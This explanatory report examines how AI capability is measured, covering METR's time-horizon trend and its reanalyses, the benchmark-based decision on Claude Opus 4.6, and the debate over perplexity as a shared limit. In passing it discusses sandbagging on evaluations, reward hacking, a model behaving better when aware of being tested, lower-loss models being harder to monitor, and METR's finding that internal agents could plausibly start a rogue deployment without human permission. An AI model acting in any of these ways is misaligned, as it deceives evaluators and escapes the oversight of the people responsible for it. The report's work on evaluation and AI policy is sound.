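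In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to the graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues published the next major version in November. Newsroom America reports that it added more open-ended tasks, and some that would take people far longer than any in the original set, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The lengths of the new tasks are estimates, as they were for most of the long tasks in version 1.1.

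### How much the numbers depend on the analysis

METR's March note examined how much the results would change under other reasonable choices:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons | Effect on their 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the test | Often a factor of 2 either way | Not given separately |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
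| Leaving out public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most others | Usually lower |
| Errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anything from 0% to 60% | Perhaps 20% higher, but anything from 0% to 50% |

Because of the shape of the fitted curve, a model's estimated time horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few careless mistakes in the original results had made the fitted curve too flat, and a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length.

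The large effect of the public tasks comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, only five of which are in the test. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at three of the RE-Bench tasks that its predecessor had found difficult. METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. Contamination is another possible explanation, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere.

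Measurements of how long tasks take humans are very uncertain too. About 80% of individual attempts take a time within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, and 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that seem longest are more likely to be overestimated, which inflates the time horizons of the best models.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, looked at human times in more detail. METR ignores the people who gave up or got a task wrong, many of whom would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded. Including them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would offset some of the reductions in METR's note. If METR's testers were faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals usually differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

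The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this reanalysis. If everybody METR timed had been twice as slow, all the horizons would be twice as long, but they would still double just as often. An error changes the trend only if it affects short and long tasks differently. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. That would make the true growth faster than METR's figure, whereas Witkin's objection, that contractors were especially slow on long tasks, would make it slower.

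Nguyen and Fithian questioned a different assumption, that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans needed, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

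Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement was for models from the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the new curves nearly matched the old ones. The result matters more for future measurements, because the much longer tasks METR is now adding could include another flat stretch or a steep one. On a flat stretch, a small improvement in a model would look like a huge jump in its horizon.

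### What this means for forecasts

An error in a model's estimated horizon has only a modest effect on forecasts. Kwa and colleagues predicted that models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. If Opus 4.6 started at 12 hours in February 2026 and horizons kept doubling every 131 days, models would get there in mid-2027. Starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, would lower the starting point by a factor of 2.3 but delay the date by only five months, to late 2027.

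Forecasts depend heavily on whether the doubling time stays the same. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth models to METR's data. The models fitted equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed widely.

Suppose one forecaster expects horizons to keep doubling every 131 days, and another expects each doubling to take 10% less time than the one before. Starting from 12 hours, their predictions differ by only about 24% after a year, far less than the uncertainty in METR's measurements. After two years, the first predicts a horizon of about 570 hours, or 14 working weeks, while the second predicts about 2,500 hours, more than a working year.

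### Lewis's argument about human time

Lewis argues that exponential growth in time horizons may come from the way human time relates to difficulty, rather than from accelerating progress. Suppose a bug depends on several on/off settings, and an engineer has to test every combination at a minute each. This takes 8 minutes with three settings, 16 minutes with four, and about 17 hours with ten. A model that learned to handle one more setting every four months would be improving steadily, but its time horizon would double every four months.

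METR's data fit this idea quite well. Lewis notes that a model's horizon is roughly an exponential function of its total score on METR's tasks, so equal gains in score multiply the horizon by equal amounts. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from models' results alone, then compared it with human times. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by about 2.26, a relationship that explained 81% of the variation. At one doubling every 131 days, a horizon grows 2.26-fold in about 154 days, so models have been gaining one unit of difficulty about every five months, with no acceleration.

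Nguyen and Fithian plotted their own estimates of each model's ability without converting them to the time tasks take humans. After they adjusted the scale, their graph was almost identical to METR's, which uses a logarithmic axis for time.

Lewis also points out that if the horizon itself measured capability, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of AI to Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5.3 hours, and Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, had one of 12 hours, a gain of about 6.7 hours. Few people would say that this step was the bigger advance.

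But this doesn't establish that progress has been steady, because the difficulty scales in these studies depend on an assumed curve, as the ECI does. Lewis concludes that AI capability has no scale on which we could tell whether progress is steady.

One reply is that time is the quantity people care about. To a company that pays its engineers by the hour, a model that can finish a 12-hour task is worth twice as much as one that can finish a 6-hour task, however much the two differ in "ability". Unlike index points, hours have a true zero and mean the same thing to everyone. Cotra considers human time the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive.

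This reply works well for a person deciding what to delegate, but value doesn't always rise with task length. An AI that can complete 12-hour tasks instead of 6-hour ones is worth little more to a company that mostly does half-hour jobs, or that can easily split its 12-hour jobs in two.

Cotra thinks longer tasks are generally easier to divide. Nobody could usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the last. A month-long software project divides more easily, and one that takes many months may be little more than a collection of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size, and a rise from 80 hours to 800 would matter much less than one from 8 to 80. Cotra doubts that splitting projects this way would fully work, since dividing a six-month project might itself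 be a two-month task. A colleague has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how many days a large team would need to complete it.

METR's graph is good evidence that models can do much longer clean tasks than they could a few years ago, but weak evidence that their underlying ability is growing exponentially. Horizons can grow exponentially while ability improves steadily.

### Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google

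If horizons matter because they measure how much work a model can take over, they should be related to the work models do in companies. In Naam's comparison, the 80% horizon implied by benchmarks was 33 times OpenAI's internal one, and the ratio for Google was 41. The forecasting scenario AI 2027 was even further off, with ratios of 111 and 114.

Naam also gives a ratio of 133 for OpenAI, which uses the best model available anywhere on 1 September instead of the models in OpenAI's data. That model's implied horizon is 26.7 hours, so OpenAI's internal horizon must be about 12 minutes. The ratio of 33 is the fairer comparison, since the 133 would be partly due to another company's lead. If the 33 uses the same 12 minutes, the benchmarks implied an 80% horizon of about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's models.

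Naam obtained the 6.6-hour figure by converting the models' ECI scores into time horizons; METR didn't measure it. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were about five times as long as 80% ones, so an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours would correspond to a 50% horizon of about 33 hours. That is twice the length at which METR called its measurements unreliable, so there are few reliable measurements to support the conversion.

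Even so, errors in the ECI scores could explain only a small part of the gap. With ECI scores rising 14 points a year and the horizon doubling every 131 days, each doubling corresponds to about 5 points. A model's score would have to be 25 points too high to make its horizon 33 times too long, and 25 points is more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Differences between the tasks probably matter more. METR's tasks are clean and self-contained, while OpenAI's are whatever its researchers asked agents to do. The human times may also be for different kinds of people. METR times people who are new to a project, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff on the same issues. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, the same task might count as 2 hours for METR and 10 or 20 minutes for OpenAI. That alone could explain most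 of the 33-fold gap, although the 5-to-18 range comes from only five issues.

Naam's addendum responds to three objections: that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the real tasks may be impossible. The last is especially important at an 80% success rate. METR checked that people could do its original tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that can't be done, perhaps because the data don't exist. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, that requirement cuts the 80% horizon to a fifth. If more than 20% are impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon.

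The success rates that OpenAI published for March and October allow a rough check of both the size of the gap and Naam's claim that it is growing. The table comes from fitting METR's kind of curve to the rates for tasks of two to four hours and of four to eight hours, treating each group as if all its tasks were of middling length:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
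| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% figures are extrapolations from much longer tasks, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two. They are still close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply, and are also consistent with slow growth in the 80% horizon. But the 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's. The gap was also smaller at 50%, since 33 hours is about 15 times 133 minutes.

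This pattern would appear if many of the requests were impossible or badly explained. Better models would succeed at more of the long tasks, but the overall success rate on short ones would stay below a fixed ceiling. The pattern would also appear if the models were unreliable and kept making occasional mistakes on easy work. An employer would care a great deal about whether the problem lies in the requests or in the models.

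Naam is right that METR's horizons, and extrapolations from them, don't measure the length of job that a company can hand over to an agent. METR gives much the same warning on its own page. The 33-fold ratio is much less certain, because it compares an extrapolated horizon for clean tasks with an estimated one for messy tasks. OpenAI or Google could make the comparison more precise by timing people as they attempt a random sample of the delegated tasks, which would show how many of the tasks were impossible and how accurate the estimated times were.

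## Benchmark scores in safety rules and proposals to limit AI

AI companies and governments also use tests to decide which precautions a model needs. A company's safety policy might set a capability threshold by naming a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and requiring stronger safeguards for any model that has it. To release a model without those safeguards, the company must show that the model is below the threshold.

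The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes two common ways to judge a model's risk from benchmark scores. A "relative" assessment compares a new model with an older one that the developer considered safe enough to release. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks, it is probably no more dangerous. A "bottleneck" assessment tests for specific capabilities that a dangerous task requires. For instance, if making a weapon requires troubleshooting failed laboratory procedures, a model that can't help with that can't guide an amateur through the whole project.

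### What a low score can rule out

A bottleneck assessment relies on the argument that any model able to do the dangerous task could also pass the test, so a model that fails the test can't do the task. This works only if the test is no harder than the dangerous task and the model failed because it lacked the ability, rather than because of a weak scaffold, a small budget, a refusal or deliberate underperformance.

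Suppose evaluators give a model 100 hacking exercises, all much easier than breaking into a well-defended bank. If the model solves only 3 of them with a good scaffold, it almost certainly can't break into the bank. If it solves 97, the test is saturated and no longer sets an upper limit on the model's ability, so the model might be able to break in. But it might also fail, because security staff could notice it or one mistake could lock it out.

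Someone who takes a score of 97% as proof that the model can break into banks may therefore overestimate the danger and hold back a useful product. Others may underestimate the danger because the previous model also scored 97% and did no harm.

The second mistake is easy to make in relative assessments. On the logistic curve that Epoch uses for its index, a 2-unit improvement raises a model's score from 50% to 88% on a benchmark of the right difficulty, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% on one that is too easy. On a 200-item test, the smaller gain is about three more correct answers, which could be chance.

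### The decision on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic ran into this problem when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its policy required stricter safeguards, called ASL-4, for any model that could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company. According to Lawrence Chan, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, Anthropic had used automated tests to rule this out for earlier models, but Opus 4.6 saturated them.

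The critical essay *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* points out that the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up on one test with an experimental scaffold. The threshold was 100-fold, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. The decision then rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic researchers, who said the model could not replace a junior colleague.

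The test and the survey are compatible, because speeding up a program is a well-defined task with an obvious measure of success, and a junior researcher has to do much more than that. But the survey is a weak substitute for a test. Even if the 16 respondents were a random sample and all said no, as many as 17% of their colleagues might have said yes, perhaps because they had found better ways to use the model.

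METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case and found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the risk, long before it could do all of a researcher's work.

METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. In its 2025 trial, programmers overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's researchers had the same bias, their "no" would be more reassuring, at least about full automation. But they also worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

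METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this partly on its own tests and partly on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Such reports can appear only after a model is released, so a company can't use their absence to decide whether to release it.

### Chan's forecast, and what could replace benchmarks

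Chan considers Opus 4.6 an early example of a general problem. If AI keeps improving at the rate of early 2026, Chan thinks that by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will probably be enough to rule out dangerous capabilities. New benchmarks may not help for long, because each one costs more than the last and models may saturate it before it is finished.

Some 2026 tests were still far from saturated at the end of the year, but a low score on a hard test isn't always useful. The best model settled only 3% of Adamczewski and Bloom's open Erdős conjectures within the budget, yet a model could fail on all of them and still help somebody make a weapon. Designers can't restore an upper bound on dangerous capabilities just by writing harder questions, since a model that fails a test harder than the dangerous task may still be able to do that task. Epoch's tests on its own work are more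 relevant to automating research. A model that can't finish those tasks to an employee's standard can't replace Epoch's staff, though it might make them much faster.

Chan discusses three alternatives to benchmarks. The first is a trial that compares people who have access to a model with people who don't. For some dangers this is close to what a regulator wants to know, but trials are slow. By the time METR published its trial of Claude Fable 5 on 30 November 2026, Anthropic had released two newer versions of Fable. Small trials can also miss large effects. If 50 people with AI and 50 without it attempt a dangerous task and 10% of each group succeed, the 95% interval for the difference extends to about 12 percentage points. That result is compatible with AI having more than doubled the success rate.

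Forecasts and expert opinion are faster, but AI has surprised well-informed forecasters too. In January 2026, before METR had measured Opus 4.6, Cotra's median forecast for the best model's 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under about 15 hours. By early March, the best horizon was already about 12 hours, and Cotra considered these forecasts much too conservative. Outsiders also may not trust surveys of a developer's own staff.

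The third option is to give outside assessors access to the companies' internal information. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment that covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. This conclusion depends on how the companies use and monitor their agents, so a public benchmark could not have supported it.

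Outsiders still have to trust the assessors. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR was allowed to say whether the company had removed information that mattered to its findings, but not to publish that information. Readers therefore knew that most of the key evidence was missing but could not judge it themselves. Using assessors still seems the most promising of the three options, because they can combine test scores with usage records and interviews and notice errors like the miscounted survey response.

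All three methods can reassure people only if the models are below the threshold. Chan points out that once models are dangerous enough, no accurate measurement will show otherwise.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

A safety rule can avoid some of this by applying before anyone has measured the capability. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, and the company counts it as met if it observes or expects the speed-up. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

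Anthropic therefore didn't need a test that could prove how much its current models were contributing. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but the estimate was very uncertain. A rule that required proof might have left the company arguing about the estimate while the models kept improving.

But outsiders can check an expectation even less easily than a score. Another company with similar evidence could say it expected no such speed-up, and nobody could point to a failed test. Investors, the main readers of a securities filing, may also see fast progress as good news, so announcing it there doesn't prove that a company is being cautious.

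### Perplexity as a shared measure

OpenAI has proposed basing limits on a measure that doesn't use test questions at all. Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a large body of text. Perplexity measures how badly they do this. If a model gives the correct tokens in a text probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

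A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. In this example, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. The essay included losses for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on company code that OpenAI had kept out of their training.

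On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The first limit, according to Altman and Brockman, should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They suggested perplexity as the shared measure, but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

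Perplexity has advantages over benchmarks. It needs no answer key, and it gives partial credit on every token instead of a pass or a fail. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the debate, reports Pachocki's claims that perplexity also sums up broad ability in one number, saturates less easily than benchmarks, and may give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Pachocki also claims that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may itself be risky.

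But nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Even an ideal model could not always predict the next token, because people can finish the same sentence in different ways. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) report in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki lists this unknown minimum as one of four problems with the proposal. The others are that scores are hard to compare between companies, don't correspond to particular dangers, and don't reflect improvements made after pretraining.

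The comparison problem is partly technical. Suppose two models each give the same word a probability of 1/16. If the first model treats the word as one token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, although it is no better at predicting the word. Researchers can fix this by measuring loss per character. The companies also test their models on different private code, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset.

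Connecting perplexity to particular dangers is harder. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), but people learned this only by building those models. Pachocki expects the next important range to be 0.68 to 0.70. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of better training methods as early as 2027.

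That range may not be far away. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then. OpenAI's best internal model in November had a loss of 0.732, so at the faster rate the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. The faster rate is based on less than a year of data. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI had little held-out code to test on. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

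### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives these figures from Kaplan's post, where the last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

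| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 176.4 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on capability. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet from 2024 and 2025 all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's code, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

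In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the record score among all open-weight reasoning models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It might do less, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other improvements. Larsen and colleagues think further training could plausibly turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

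Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measure. Under a limit, they would gain from making their models look less capable than they are, whereas ordinary benchmarks reward inflated scores. They could change how they end pretraining, or train towards a slightly different goal, in ways that raise the loss without weakening the finished model. They would lose almost no business by doing this, since customers don't pay for low perplexity. By contrast, to lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to make its product worse or lie.

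Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be very capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text that contains a Z, because it gives the correct token a probability of zero. A developer could also raise a model's loss in a less obvious way. Suppose a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 0.69. Training it to give one correct token in a hundred a probability of one in a million would raise the loss to 0.82. That increase is larger than the whole improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

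Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, or train the model a little further to see whether its predictions quickly improve. But Larsen and colleagues warn that some cases would be unclear, such as when a company has other reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once.

Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. They could take a smaller pretrained model and train it much harder on tasks with rewards. Anthropic uses thousands of such tasks, and a flaw in even one can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, four models with similar later training scored as follows:

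| Model, from smallest to largest | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

This is thin evidence that stronger pretraining makes models safer. The comparison covers only four models, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, which may be why it behaved better. The comparison also doesn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning, which is what the argument is about. Stronger pretraining has its own danger too. OpenAI found that models with a lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors would also improve.

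Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better training methods while a limit was in force, so capabilities could jump if someone stole those methods or a company broke the agreement. They still think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing, as long as a reasonable third party judged compliance, and they would like it much more if it also restricted the search for better methods.

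### Combining measures, or doing without them

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding other measures. These include a capability index for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved humans remain. Outside evaluators embedded in the companies would test models before release. According to 机器之心, Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting them.

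A capability index would take reinforcement learning into account, but it would bring back the problems of benchmarks. Epoch's score for GPT-6 Astra rose from 166 to 169 without any change in the model, so the recalculation could have put a company over a limit of 168. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests including private benchmarks to make the index harder to game. Private questions would help against leaked answers, but not against a model that deliberately did badly.

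Lawmakers have often used computing power instead, because it is easier to measure than ability. Laws in California and New York set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ calculations in training. But 机器之心 reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some of the most capable in the world, with less than that. Kaplan thinks better training methods might let a company stay at the frontier without ever exceeding the threshold. Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵, which would cover more models for now but would become outdated in the same way.

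The AI Futures Project also suggests a rule that depends on a date instead of a score. Companies could use a model for AI research only after a set number of months, perhaps nine, had passed since they finished training it. Inspectors would need to check when training ended and which models the researchers were using, but nobody would have to measure how capable a model was. The rule would delay weak and strong models equally, and nine months might still be too short to make a very dangerous model safe.
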